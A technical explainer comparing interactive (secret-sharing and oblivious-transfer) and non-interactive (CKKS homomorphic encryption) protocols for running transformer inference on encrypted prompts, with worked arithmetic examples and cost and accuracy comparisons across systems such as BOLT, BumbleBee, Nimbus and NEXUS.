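# Interactive and non-interactive protocols for private transformer inference: what each hides and what each costs

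## What private inference is and the tools it uses

Private transformer inference means running a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on an input that the machine doing the computation cannot read. Inference means running a model that has already been trained. In the usual setting, a client holds a prompt, and a server runs the model and usually holds its weights, the numbers that training produced. Cryptographers have built two families of protocols for this. In an interactive protocol, the client and server exchange messages throughout the computation, while in a non-interactive one, the client sends one encrypted request and receives one encrypted reply.

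*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) motivates the problem with a hospital that wants a summary of a patient's clinical history. The history is confidential, and the best model for the job belongs to a company that spent a great deal to train it and will not share the weights. Normally, the hospital sends the text in readable form and relies on the company's promises about storage and use. Some alternatives need much less cryptography than private inference protocols do. The hospital could run a model on its own machines if it can get the weights and afford the hardware, or the company could run its model in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, if the hospital trusts the enclave hardware. The cryptographic protocols are for users who cannot run a suitable model themselves and are unwilling to trust an enclave.

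### The ideal, and who might cheat

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines security by comparison with an ideal world, where a third party whom everybody trusts completely does the computation. The hospital would give this party the note, and the company would give it the weights. The third party would run the model, give the summary to the hospital and give the company nothing. Under this definition, a real protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it could also be achieved in the ideal world.

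*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines private inference by two requirements. The protocol must output the model's correct result, and each party must have a simulator, an algorithm that uses only what that party is entitled to know to generate a record of the protocol that no efficient test can tell from the real one. The client's simulator gets the client's input and the output, while the server's gets only the model. If the server could have generated the whole record from its own weights, the real protocol cannot have taught it anything about the prompt.

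The definition does not cover what the output itself reveals. The hospital is supposed to learn the summary, and a client that collects many outputs may work out things about the model from them. Li and colleagues put such attacks out of scope. Not every system tries to protect both the prompt and the weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, for example, treat the weights as public and protect only the prompt.

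A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way, for example by sending malformed messages, stopping halfway, or lying about intermediate results. Evans and colleagues argue that the semi-honest model, though it assumes a weak attacker, fits some realistic cases well, such as a company that behaves properly today but whose stored records might be breached later. Most work on private inference assumes semi-honest parties, largely because this allows faster protocols.

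Security against malicious parties is a stronger guarantee, but it does not by itself ensure that the company runs the model it advertised. In the ideal world each party still chooses its own input, and the model is the company's input. The company can therefore secretly substitute a cheaper model unless something else in the design ties it to particular weights.

### What a transformer block computes

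Before a transformer does anything, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each, its embedding. Private systems generally leave both steps to the client, which means that the client holds the embedding table, itself a piece of the model. The result is a matrix $X$ with one row per token. It passes through a stack of blocks that all have the same form: 12 of them in BERT-base, a small model that researchers often use for tests, and 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. One block, in the order that Llama uses, goes like this:

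| Step | Computation | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize | rescale each row of $X$ by its own typical size | nonlinear function |
| Form queries, keys, values | $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$ | product with fixed weights |
| Score tokens against each other | $QK^T/\sqrt{d}$ | product of two prompt-dependent matrices |
| Turn scores into proportions | $P = \mathrm{Softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})$ | nonlinear function |
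| Mix the values | $PV$ | product of two prompt-dependent matrices |
| Project back, then add the block's input | $(PV)W_O + X$ | product with fixed weights |
| Normalize again | as in the first step | nonlinear function |
| Feed-forward network, then add its input | $W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$ | fixed weights around a nonlinear function |

Here $d$ is the length of a key vector. Real models run several smaller copies of the attention steps (everything from $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to $PV$) in parallel and join the results. BERT normalizes after each half of the block instead of before it. Llama replaces GELU with a related function, SiLU, and multiplies SiLU's output entry by entry with a second prompt-dependent vector.

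The right-hand column matters more to a cryptographer than the middle one. The server knows one factor in a product with fixed weights, but it must not see either factor in $QK^T$ or $PV$ because both depend on the prompt. These products therefore take more work, and the nonlinear functions take even more. Softmax needs exponentials and a division, normalization needs an inverse square root, and GELU multiplies its input by the standard normal cumulative probability. The tools below can only add and multiply, so these functions must be built from those operations or handled by a special protocol. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, report a 2022 baseline in which the nonlinear layers took more than 85% of the running time.

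### Secret sharing and oblivious transfer

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of methods that let parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Most MPC systems for transformers use additive secret sharing.

In arithmetic modulo 100, only the last two digits of a number count. To share the secret number 7, the hospital picks 62 at random, keeps it, and gives the company 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7. The company learns nothing about the secret, because the random choice made 45 as likely as any other number, whatever the secret. If the two also hold shares of 5, with 31 at the hospital and 74 at the company, they can add the secrets by each adding their own shares. The hospital gets 93 and the company gets 19 (from 119), and 93 + 19 = 112, which is 12. Neither side needs to send a message for this, or for multiplying a secret by a constant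 that both sides know.

Multiplying 7 by 5 is harder, because each side would need the other's shares. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple: shares, prepared earlier, of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c$. Say $a$ is 4 (shares 90 and 14), $b$ is 9 (shares 57 and 52) and $c$ is 36 (shares 71 and 65), the hospital's share coming first each time. Neither side knows $a$, $b$ or $c$. By subtracting shares and announcing the results, they reveal $d = 7 - a = 3$ and $e = 5 - b = -4$ to each other. This is safe, since the random $a$ and $b$ mask the secrets completely. Now

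$$7 \times 5 = de + db + ea + c,$$

and every term on the right is either public or already in shares. One side, here the hospital, includes the public term $de$. It computes −12 + 3·57 − 4·90 + 71 = −130, which is 70 modulo 100. The company computes 3·52 − 4·14 + 65 = 165, which is 65. And 70 + 65 = 135, which is 35.

Real systems do the same modulo a large power of two. Multiplying two shared secrets takes a message in each direction and one triple. In the hospital's case, multiplying by a fixed weight also takes messages, because only the company knows the weight and the hospital cannot multiply its own share by it. Protocols handle this step with homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer.

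Oblivious transfer lets a receiver choose one of a sender's two messages. The sender does not learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Interactive protocols use it mostly for operations that depend on individual bits, such as comparing two numbers, where additive shares are of little direct use.

### Homomorphic encryption and CKKS

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. The server adds or multiplies ciphertexts, and the client, who alone has the secret key, decrypts the result. Cryptographers proposed the idea in 1978, and in 2009 Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme, which can compute any function.

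Most non-interactive designs use CKKS, a scheme named after the initials of its four inventors. Cheon, Kim and colleagues presented it in 2017 in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. Schemes of this type have to add a little random noise to every ciphertext to be secure, and earlier ones kept the noise separate from the message. CKKS lets the noise sit in the message's lowest digits and treats it as rounding error. The decrypted result is therefore approximate, which is normally good enough for a neural network.

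**Slots and rotations.** A CKKS ciphertext holds a long vector of numbers, each in its own slot. A common choice of parameters gives 32,768 slots; Kanpak and Unat (2026) use 16,384 in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. Addition and multiplication act on each slot separately, across all slots at once. Combining numbers from different slots requires a rotation, which shifts the whole vector cyclically, for example from [0, 1, 2, 3] to [3, 0, 1, 2].

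To compute the dot product of an encrypted vector [1, 2, 3, 4] and a row of weights [2, 0, 1, 3], the server first multiplies them slot by slot, which gives [2, 0, 3, 12], still encrypted. It rotates this result by one place and adds the rotated copy to the original, giving [14, 2, 3, 15]. It then rotates that by two places and adds again, and every slot holds the answer, 17. A vector of 1,024 numbers would need ten rotations instead of two. The arrangement of numbers in slots is called the packing, and much of the research on encrypted transformers is about finding packings that need fewer rotations and fewer ciphertexts.

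CKKS multiplies each number by a scale factor so that it can store fractions as whole numbers. Multiplying two such numbers squares the factor. The server then rescales the result by dividing by the factor and rounding, which also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, the large number that bounds all its arithmetic. The modulus can shrink only a limited number of times, and each reduction is called a level. Multiplications use up levels, even when one factor is an unencrypted weight. Additions and rotations do not, as the background section of *FESC* (2026), a paper on a different kind of encrypted model, explains. Levels add up only when multiplications follow one another. Computing $x^8$ takes three successive squarings and therefore three levels, while ten thousand products computed side by side take one.

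**Bootstrapping.** A ciphertext with no levels left cannot be multiplied further, and a transformer needs far more successive multiplications than any practical modulus allows. Bootstrapping restores the levels. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same value without anyone reading it. According to Chen, Song and Chillotti, in *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, the first such procedure for CKKS came a year after the scheme. Bootstrapping uses up some levels and adds a little error. In Kanpak and Unat's configuration, it leaves 13 usable levels and takes 368 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100 processor, so designers plan everything else around bootstrapping rarely.

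**Evaluation keys.** A CKKS ciphertext is a pair $(b, a)$, and decrypting it means computing $b + as$, where $s$ is the secret key. When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, what it really has is

$$(b_1 + a_1s)(b_2 + a_2s) = b_1b_2 + (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)s + a_1a_2s^2.$$

The $s^2$ term does not fit into a pair, so the client prepares in advance an encryption of $s^2$ under its own key $s$, which the server uses to fold the term into the other two. This step is called key switching. Rotations need it too, because a rotated ciphertext is encrypted under a scrambled version of $s$, and each rotation distance needs its own key. Together these keys are called the evaluation keys. They are public in the sense that the server can hold them without being able to decrypt anything, but they belong to one client and do not work on another client's ciphertexts. With bootstrapping, the argument for their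 security must also assume that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under itself. Kanpak and Unat point out that every deployment that bootstraps makes this assumption.

### Rounds, traffic and the word "non-interactive"

A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. The Beaver multiplication above takes one round, since $d$ and $e$ can be sent together, and a million independent multiplications can share that round. In protocols that compute on shares, the number of rounds usually grows with the depth of the circuit, because each step needs the result of the one before. Some MPC methods, such as Yao's garbled circuits, take a constant number of rounds at any depth. In Yao's method, one party encrypts a whole logic circuit for the other to evaluate.

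How long a round lasts depends on the round trip, the time a message needs to reach the other side and an answer to come back. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, who compare MPC with homomorphic encryption, take 70 milliseconds for a wide-area network and 0.02 milliseconds for a local one. A protocol with 1,000 rounds, each a question and an answer, then spends 70 seconds waiting on the wide-area network and a fiftieth of a second on the local one, however fast the processors are. (If both sides speak at the same moment, a round needs only about half a round trip.)

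Total traffic is the number of bytes sent, and bandwidth determines how long they take to send. Ten gigabytes take over two minutes at 70 megabytes per second and ten seconds at one gigabyte per second. A faster line shortens this transfer time but not the 70 seconds.

*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interactive from non-interactive inference by the number of communication rounds. Interactive inference needs many rounds, typically some for every layer. Non-interactive inference needs only one, in which the client sends its encrypted input and the server computes the whole model on ciphertexts and returns the encrypted result. This takes more computation, because the server does under encryption everything that the two parties would otherwise have done by exchanging messages.

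The label usually doesn't cover setup. The server needs the client's evaluation keys before it can multiply anything, and in the protocols of Kanpak and Unat and of Fan and colleagues, the client sends them along with the encrypted input. A client that keeps its secret key can reuse the evaluation keys, so it is reasonable to count them once. Interactive protocols also have a preparatory stage, usually called the offline phase, but its products can be used only once. If two secrets were masked with the same Beaver triple, the difference between the two announced values of $d$ would be the difference between the secrets. Each new request therefore needs new triples, so omitting the offline phase from a cost comparison hides more of the cost than omitting the evaluation keys.

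"Non-interactive" also commonly describes a single pass through the model. Text generation takes one pass per new token, so a system can be non-interactive within each pass and still need the client to decrypt and re-encrypt between passes.

### Where the two families came from

Both approaches started with image models. CryptoNets, an early homomorphic system, classified a batch of 4,096 small images of handwritten digits with 250 seconds of computation and about 370 megabytes of traffic. MiniONN, from 2017, combined MPC with homomorphic encryption to turn an ordinary neural network into a private service. The later CrypTFlow2, built on oblivious transfer, could run ResNet-50, a full-sized image classifier, but by Zeng and colleagues' figures this took about an hour on a wide-area network and 371 gigabytes of traffic. CryptoNets ran a much smaller network, so these figures do not rank the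 two approaches, but they do show that the main burden is computation for the homomorphic system and communication for the interactive one.

Work on transformers began in earnest in 2022, with systems such as THE-X and Iron. Li and colleagues, in the 2024 survey, give two reasons why the protocols for image models did not carry over directly. Image models mostly multiply a matrix by a vector, whereas transformers repeatedly multiply large matrices by each other. Image models can also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and needs only a comparison, whereas transformers use Softmax, GELU and layer normalization throughout. Most of the two-party systems that followed were interactive, and used homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear functions. NEXUS, introduced by Zhang, Yang and colleagues in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*,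 was the first to remove the interaction. It computes the whole transformer on the server after one encrypted request.

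## How an interactive protocol computes one transformer block

In most two-party systems that came before or alongside NEXUS, the client and the server each hold a share of every number in the computation between steps. Because every step starts and ends with shares, designers can replace one step without changing the others, and much of the progress since 2022 came from such replacements.

At the start, the client knows the embedding matrix $X$ and the server knows nothing about it, which already counts as a sharing in which the server's share is zero. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also computes the embedding lookup privately, as a matrix product, so the client needs no copy of the embedding table.

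### Multiplying by the server's weights

Take two tokens with two numbers each, and do the arithmetic modulo 100 as before:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad XW = \begin{pmatrix}7&18\\8&22\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the middle of a model, nobody holds $X$ itself. Suppose the client's share $X_c$ and the server's share $X_s$ are

$$X_c = \begin{pmatrix}62&15\\40&91\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_s = \begin{pmatrix}41&86\\62&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

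The server also holds $W$. The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The client encrypts $X_c$ under its own key and sends the ciphertext.
2. The server adds $X_s$ to it, which gives an encryption of $X$, and multiplies by $W$, which gives an encryption of $XW$.
3. The server picks a random matrix $R$, subtracts it under encryption, and sends back an encryption of $XW - R$.
4. The client decrypts this and keeps it as its share of the product. The server keeps $R$ as its own.

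If $R$ has the rows (34, 90) and (57, 6), the client decrypts the rows (73, 28) and (51, 16). Adding the two shares gives 107, 118, 108 and 22, which are 7, 18, 8 and 22 modulo 100.

The random mask $R$ keeps the client from seeing $XW$. In the first block the client knows $X$, so it could solve for the weights from a few unmasked products. The noise in the returned ciphertext also depends on $W$, so the server adds extra noise to hide that dependence. *BOLT* points out that going back to shares also keeps noise from building up far, because the client encrypts afresh before each new product, so neither party has to bootstrap.

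This step takes one exchange, which must finish before the next step starts. The server cannot multiply until the client's message arrives, and the nonlinear function that follows needs both new shares. In published tables, the message in each direction usually counts as a separate round, so this step is listed as two rounds.

### Fitting matrices into ciphertexts

A ciphertext in these systems holds a polynomial with, typically, 8,192 coefficients, so the designer has to decide how to lay a matrix product out in it. Iron, the 2022 system against which the later ones measured themselves, hides dot products inside polynomial products. To multiply the row (3, 1) of $X$ by the column (2, 1) of $W$, write the row backwards as $1 + 3x$ and the column forwards as $2 + x$. Then

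$$(1+3x)(2+x) = 2 + 7x + 3x^2,$$

and the middle coefficient is the 7 we want. The other two coefficients are waste, but they travel back to the client all the same, because a ciphertext normally travels whole. With real matrices, most of what Iron's server returns is waste.

BOLT, from 2024, fills the whole ciphertext. It uses an encryption scheme with slots, like CKKS but with exact arithmetic, and builds the product column by column. The first column of $XW$ is $2\cdot(3,2) + 1\cdot(1,4) = (7,8)$, so the server only has to scale encrypted columns and add them. Pang and colleagues calculated how many ciphertexts are needed to produce one attention head's queries in BERT-base, which means multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 64 one. Gazelle, an older system for image models, would need 1,664, Iron needs 56 and BOLT needs 13. But BOLT needs rotations, and Iron doesn't. The direct version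 takes 756 rotations, which the server can cut to 43 by rotating a few inputs first, summing, and then rotating a few partial sums.

BumbleBee, which circulated as a preprint in 2023, keeps Iron's polynomials but removes the unneeded coefficients from the result. In these rings of polynomials with $N$ coefficients, replacing $x$ by $x^{N+1}$ flips the sign of every odd power, and the server can do this under encryption with about as much computation as a rotation. When it adds the flipped copy to the original, the odd powers cancel and the even ones double. Further substitutions remove more terms until, for example, only every 64th coefficient is left. The server then shifts several of these polynomials by different amounts and adds them, so that the useful coefficients of one fall into the gaps of another. For a 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product, Lu and colleagues measured a drop in traffic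 from 30.16 to 5.02 megabytes. An earlier packing method saved just as much traffic but took 7.07 seconds on a local network, compared with 0.51 seconds for BumbleBee's method.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nimbus*, turned the exchange around. The weights never change, so the server encrypts them once, under its own key, and the client stores the ciphertexts on disk. From then on the client does the multiplying. In the example, the client holds encryptions of the weight rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), and the first row of its share is (62, 15). It computes

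$$62\cdot(2,5) + 15\cdot(1,3) = (139, 355),$$

which is (39, 55) modulo 100, still encrypted. It subtracts a random mask, say (20, 70), and sends the result to the server, which decrypts (19, 85). The server adds the product of its own share with the weights, which is (68, 63), and ends up with (87, 48). Together with the client's mask this makes (107, 118), or (7, 18), as before. Only one message has crossed the network instead of two. The result is also a whole row in neighbouring coefficients, so several rows fit side by side into one ciphertext without any cleaning up.

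NEXUS compares several of these packings on a 256 × 768 by 768 × 64 product, with 4,096 numbers to a ciphertext. Iron needs 111 ciphertexts, and BOLT and BumbleBee need 52 each. To reach 52, BOLT's server performs 384 key switchings and BumbleBee's performs 1,536, while Iron's performs none. The formula in Nimbus gives four ciphertexts for the same product, after a one-time download of 768 encrypted rows. The drawback is the load on the client, which must hold the current layer's encrypted weights in memory (180 or 720 megabytes for BERT-base). Nimbus assumes, as earlier two-party systems did, that the client's processor and memory are on the scale of the server's. Its tests used 64 virtual processors on each side, which a hospital could provide but a phone could not.

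### Products in which both factors are private

The attention scores $QK^T$ are harder, because neither side knows either factor. Take the numbers 7 and 8 from the first column of the example. The client's shares are 73 and 51, and the server's are 34 and 57. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$(73+34)(51+57) = 73\cdot51 + 34\cdot57 + 73\cdot57 + 34\cdot51.$$

The client computes the first term alone and the server the second, which come to 23 and 38 modulo 100. In each of the other two terms, the client holds one factor and the server holds the other, so the parties can compute it as they compute a product with the weights, using one party's share in place of the weights. These terms come to 61 and 34, again in shares, and the total is 156, or 56 modulo 100. *East* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and Lu and colleagues compute attention products this way, with whole matrices in place of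 single numbers. The parties can compute the two mixed products at the same time, so the extra work adds ciphertexts but no rounds.

BOLT computes $QK^T$ without first converting $Q$ and $K$ to shares. Its server multiplies the encrypted $X$ by the weights to get encrypted $Q$ and $K$, multiplies those two ciphertexts together, and sends only the masked scores to the client. One exchange therefore covers everything from $X$ to $QK^T$, whereas Pang and colleagues counted 38 one-way messages for Iron. But doing the multiplications in sequence under encryption increases the noise, so the ciphertexts have to be larger.

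*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) extends this idea in a system called BLB, which splits layers into small operations and fuses neighbouring linear ones so that the data leave encryption less often. The longer chains need larger numbers, so BLB computes the chains in CKKS and securely converts the results into shares. On two BERT models and GPT2-base, BLB needed 21 times less traffic than BOLT and half as much as BumbleBee. Nimbus's reported traffic on BERT-base was 60% lower than BumbleBee's, excluding the encrypted weights that the client downloads once, so BLB and Nimbus may need similar amounts of traffic.

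### Comparing and truncating

To compute the nonlinear functions, the protocol must also check which range a number falls in, such as above 3 or below −5. Each of these checks reduces to finding the sign of a shared number.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 16, with 8 to 15 representing −8 to −1, so that the top one of the four bits shows the sign. If the client holds 6 and the server holds 7, the secret is their sum, 13, which represents −3. Neither share has its top bit set. The sum is negative because the lower three bits of the shares, 6 and 7, add up to at least 8 and so carry into the top bit. In general, the sign bit is the exclusive-or of the two top bits and this carry bit. Each party knows the top bit of its own share, but the carry depends on a comparison between two private numbers, in this case whether the client's 6 is at least 8 − 7 = 1.

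The parties make this comparison with oblivious transfer. BumbleBee uses a protocol from the earlier CrypTFlow2, in which the parties split their numbers into four-bit digits. For each digit, the server prepares 16 messages, one for every value the client's digit could have. Each message records whether that value is smaller than the server's digit and whether the two are equal. The server scrambles all 16 with the same random bits, which it keeps as its share, and the client fetches only the message for its own digit. The parties then merge the results in pairs. The higher digit decides each pair unless the client's and server's higher digits are equal, in which case the lower digit decides. Each merge multiplies shared bits, which takes another message. A 64-bit number has 16 digits, so there are four levels of merging, and each level has to wait for the one below.

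At the end, each side holds a random-looking bit, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the two. Neither side knows the answer, but a multiplexer can use two more oblivious transfers to give the parties fresh shares of a chosen number if the answer is one, and shares of zero if it is zero.

Truncation, which follows almost every multiplication, also relies on comparison. These systems store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places, using 18 of 64 bits for the fraction in most of BumbleBee and 12 of 37 in BOLT's Softmax. In a decimal version with two places, 1.5 is stored as 150 and 2.5 as 250. Their product is 37,500, which has four decimal places, so the parties must drop two digits to get 375, the stored form of 3.75.

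Now suppose the parties hold 37,500 modulo a million as the shares 812,345 and 225,155. If each drops the last two digits of its share, they hold 8,123 and 2,251, which add up to 10,374. The excess of 10,000 appears because the original shares added up to more than a million and wrapped around. Checking for the wrap involves both private shares, so the parties need another comparison. With its result in shared form, they can subtract the 10,000 and reach 374. This is one less than the exact answer, 375, but the systems mostly leave this error uncorrected.

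Much of the engineering has gone into reducing this overhead. Ding and colleagues add a large constant to every number before truncating, which guarantees that the secret is positive, so the wrap bit can be computed from the top bit of each share without a full comparison. Nimbus computes GELU and the exponentials in 32-bit arithmetic and everything else in 64-bit. Converting back to 64 bits also requires the wrap bit, but Nimbus reuses the one produced by the truncation just before. BOLT must convert between moduli, because its slots require arithmetic modulo a prime and its comparisons work modulo a power of two. It converts in one direction only and accepts a small chance of error in the other. BumbleBee uses a power of two throughout, which Lu and colleagues give as an important reason for its lead over BOLT.

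### GELU, Softmax and normalization

The protocol can use comparisons and multiplexers to approximate a smooth function with several low-degree polynomials, each accurate on one interval. GELU suits this method because it is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost equal to its input for large positive ones, so only the inputs in between need a fitted polynomial.

| System | GELU | Exponential inside Softmax |
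|---|---|---|
| Iron | lookup tables | lookup tables |
| East | eight pieces, up to degree 3 | eight pieces, up to degree 3 |
| BOLT | degree 4 between −2.7 and 2.7 | degree 2, after splitting off powers of two |
| BumbleBee | degree 3 from −5 to −1.97, degree 6 from there to 3 | six successive squarings |
| Nimbus | degree 2 from about −2.1 to 0.2 | degree 3 above about −4, zero below |

BumbleBee's degree-6 piece is

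$$0.0085 + 0.5x + 0.3603x^2 - 0.0377x^4 + 0.0018x^6.$$

At $x=1$ this gives 0.833, while the true value of GELU is 0.841. The largest error anywhere between −5 and 3 is about 0.015.

The parties evaluate every piece for every input, because computing only the right one would reveal which interval the input lies in. Multiplexers then select the valid result. BumbleBee compares each input with three fixed thresholds, and Lu and colleagues found that merging the three oblivious transfers into one with longer messages cut the computing time for GELU by 35%. They also ignore the last few bits in the comparison, so an input of −1.98 may be assigned to the wrong piece. This changes the result little because they fitted the two polynomials to agree around the breakpoint.

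The degree of a polynomial matters because its higher powers are computed from lower ones, in sequence. To reach $x^6$, BumbleBee squares $x$, multiplies by $x$ to get $x^3$, and squares again, with a truncation after each product. BOLT uses the fact that GELU minus $x/2$ is symmetric around zero, so it only has to fit positive inputs. It also rearranges the coefficients in advance, so a degree-4 polynomial needs two multiplications instead of three. Nimbus fits its polynomial to the inputs that occur in practice. In the fourth layer of BERT-base, GELU's inputs cluster around −3, and fewer than a tenth of them are above zero. Nimbus therefore weights the errors by how often each input occurs, and reports that a quadratic is enough.

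Softmax takes longer, because it is several functions in a row. The parties first find the largest score in each row, using a sequence of comparisons, and subtract it from the others. All inputs to the exponential are then zero or negative, which keeps the results between 0 and 1. BOLT writes each input as a multiple of −ln 2 plus a remainder $p$ between −ln 2 and 0, and uses

$$e^{p} \approx 0.3585\,(p+1.353)^2 + 0.344.$$

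For an input of −1, the multiple is 1 and $p$ is −0.307. The formula gives 0.736, and halving it once gives 0.368, which matches $e^{-1}$ to three places. The number of halvings is secret, so the parties run a series of multiplexers, each of which either halves the value or leaves it unchanged. BumbleBee uses $(1 + x/64)^{64}$, which takes six successive squarings.

Next the parties add up the exponentials, which requires no communication, and compute $1/s$, where $s$ is the sum. They can use Newton's method, which starts with a guess $y$ and repeatedly replaces it with $y(2 - sy)$. For $s = 4$ and a first guess of 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each repetition takes two multiplications in sequence. The parties fix the number of repetitions beforehand, because stopping as soon as the answer is good enough would reveal something about $s$. Ding and colleagues note that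 the largest exponential is always exactly 1, so for a row of $n$ scores the sum lies between 1 and $n$. This lets them choose a starting guess and a number of repetitions that keep the error within a set limit.

Lu and colleagues observe that Softmax code commonly divides every entry by its row's sum, although computing one reciprocal per row and multiplying each entry by it is much more efficient. They think this mistake, more than anything in the function itself, explains why several papers had found Softmax to be the bottleneck.

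Normalization needs each row's mean and spread. East multiplies through by the row length $n$ so the parties can subtract the mean locally, without division. They then square the results, add them up, and find one over the square root of the sum $s$ by a similar iteration, $y \leftarrow \tfrac12 y(3 - sy^2)$, before multiplying it into the row. Pang and colleagues report that Iron's optimized normalization broke the path that adds a block's input to its output, which would have left the model guessing almost at random. They removed the optimization when they rebuilt Iron for comparison.

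### Why the rounds add up

In BERT-base with 128 tokens, one layer applies GELU to 393,216 numbers. These evaluations are independent, so they all share the same rounds. Squarings, truncations, merges and Newton steps, however, form chains in which each step needs the previous result. The chains run one after another within a block, and the blocks run one after another through the model. The number of rounds therefore hardly depends on matrix width.

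The table gives counts for one layer of BERT-base, treating each direction of communication as a separate round. Iron appears twice because two groups rebuilt it with different components, so the first two columns are not directly comparable with the last three. A dash means the group gave no figure for that system.

| Step | Iron, rebuilt for BOLT | BOLT | Iron, rebuilt for Nimbus | BumbleBee | Nimbus |
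|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $X$ to $QK^T$ | 38 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Softmax | 252 | 232 | 110 | 70 | 60 |
| Softmax result times $V$ | 36 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Other three products with weights | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| GELU | 256 | 88 | 65 | 46 | 24 |
| Normalization | 218 | 220 | – | – | – |

BOLT's column adds up to 550 rounds, or 6,600 over 12 layers. Pang and colleagues counted 10,509 for a whole run, so more than a third of the rounds fall in steps that the per-layer figures leave out, probably including rescaling and conversions. The linear steps account for only ten of the 550 rounds, so nearly all the waiting comes from the nonlinear functions. BOLT cut Iron's traffic by a factor of 4.7 but its rounds by a factor of only 1.3, so its speedup over Iron on nonlinear functions was smaller on slow networks than on fast ones.

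Some designers have therefore replaced the functions. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (Liu and Liu, 2023) swaps the transformer's resource-heavy operations for ones that suit private computation, and other systems use cruder versions of Softmax and GELU. This usually requires retraining and can reduce accuracy. Pang and colleagues put the loss for MPCFormer, one such system, at over five percentage points on small datasets. BOLT has a milder option of this kind, which ranks the tokens by attention score, using a sorting procedure that reveals nothing, and drops the lower half.

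### How close the results come to the original model

Measured accuracy losses are small where the protocols follow the original functions closely. Lu and colleagues tested existing models without retraining them, and ran the actual BumbleBee protocol instead of simulating its errors. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base scored 70.04% with and without the protocol. On QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, its score went from 90.3% to 90.2%. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment scored by correlation, it went from 0.616 to 0.608. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.17% to 72.57%.

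BOLT fine-tunes its models to adapt to the approximations and lower-precision numbers. On three of four tests, the fine-tuned model scored within about 0.6 points of published figures for the ordinary model. On the fourth, STS-B, which measures sentence similarity, the score fell from 89.6 to 88.0. Dropping half the tokens raised the STS-B score slightly, to 88.4, so the discarded tokens contributed little, at least on these tests.

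Nimbus uses the simplest polynomials, and without retraining it scores lower than the original model. Across eight language tests, the original model averaged 83.12, BumbleBee 83.11 and Nimbus 82.53. A light round of fine-tuning raised Nimbus to 83.04. A provider willing to retrain can therefore use the simpler polynomials with almost no drop in score, while one that wants to serve an existing model unchanged is better off with BumbleBee's.

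However, the tests are small. RTE has 277 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.36 points, and the QNLI difference is one answer in a thousand. The tests also require only one label per input. Lu and colleagues did run LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and produced a token, but they tested accuracy only on BERT-base and the image classifier. In generated text, every token depends on the ones before it, so an early error could change everything after it, and single-label tests would not show this.

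## How a non-interactive protocol computes one transformer block

In a non-interactive protocol, the server computes the same block alone. It holds the weights in plaintext, while everything that depends on the prompt stays in CKKS ciphertexts until the client decrypts the reply. Because the client no longer re-encrypts intermediate results, the server has to bootstrap ciphertexts to keep multiplying. It also cannot compare numbers through oblivious transfer, so it uses polynomials instead. Two parties who hold shares can pack them differently for each matrix product, but the server can move an encrypted number to another slot only by rotating the whole ciphertext.

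### Multiplying by the weights

The small example from the previous section was

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad XW = \begin{pmatrix}7&18\\8&22\end{pmatrix}.$$

NEXUS computes this product row by row. The first row is $3\cdot(2,5) + 1\cdot(1,3) = (7,18)$, so the server needs one ciphertext with a 3 in every slot and another with a 1 in every slot. It multiplies each by the corresponding row of $W$ and adds the results, without any rotation. But with a real prompt, $X$ has 128 × 768 = 98,304 entries, and each needs its own ciphertext.

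Zhang and colleagues therefore let the client write the entries into polynomial coefficients, 65,536 to a ciphertext. The server isolates the even powers with the sign-flipping substitution that BumbleBee uses to clean up its results, and isolates the odd powers by shifting the polynomial by one place before the same substitution. After 16 rounds of halving, each ciphertext holds one entry as a constant polynomial, which decodes to the same number in every slot. The client sends two ciphertexts instead of 98,304, but the server performs about two substitutions per coefficient, and each takes about as long as a rotation.

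Rotations are slow because each one requires a key switch. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed the parts of a rotation in Microsoft's SEAL library and found that the shuffling itself took less than 1% of the total time. Designers therefore compare systems by counting key switches.

Like BOLT, MOAI builds $XW$ column by column. BOLT puts several columns of $X$ into one ciphertext and so has to rotate. MOAI gives every column its own ciphertext, so the server only scales ciphertexts by single weights and adds them, which avoids key switches in these products.

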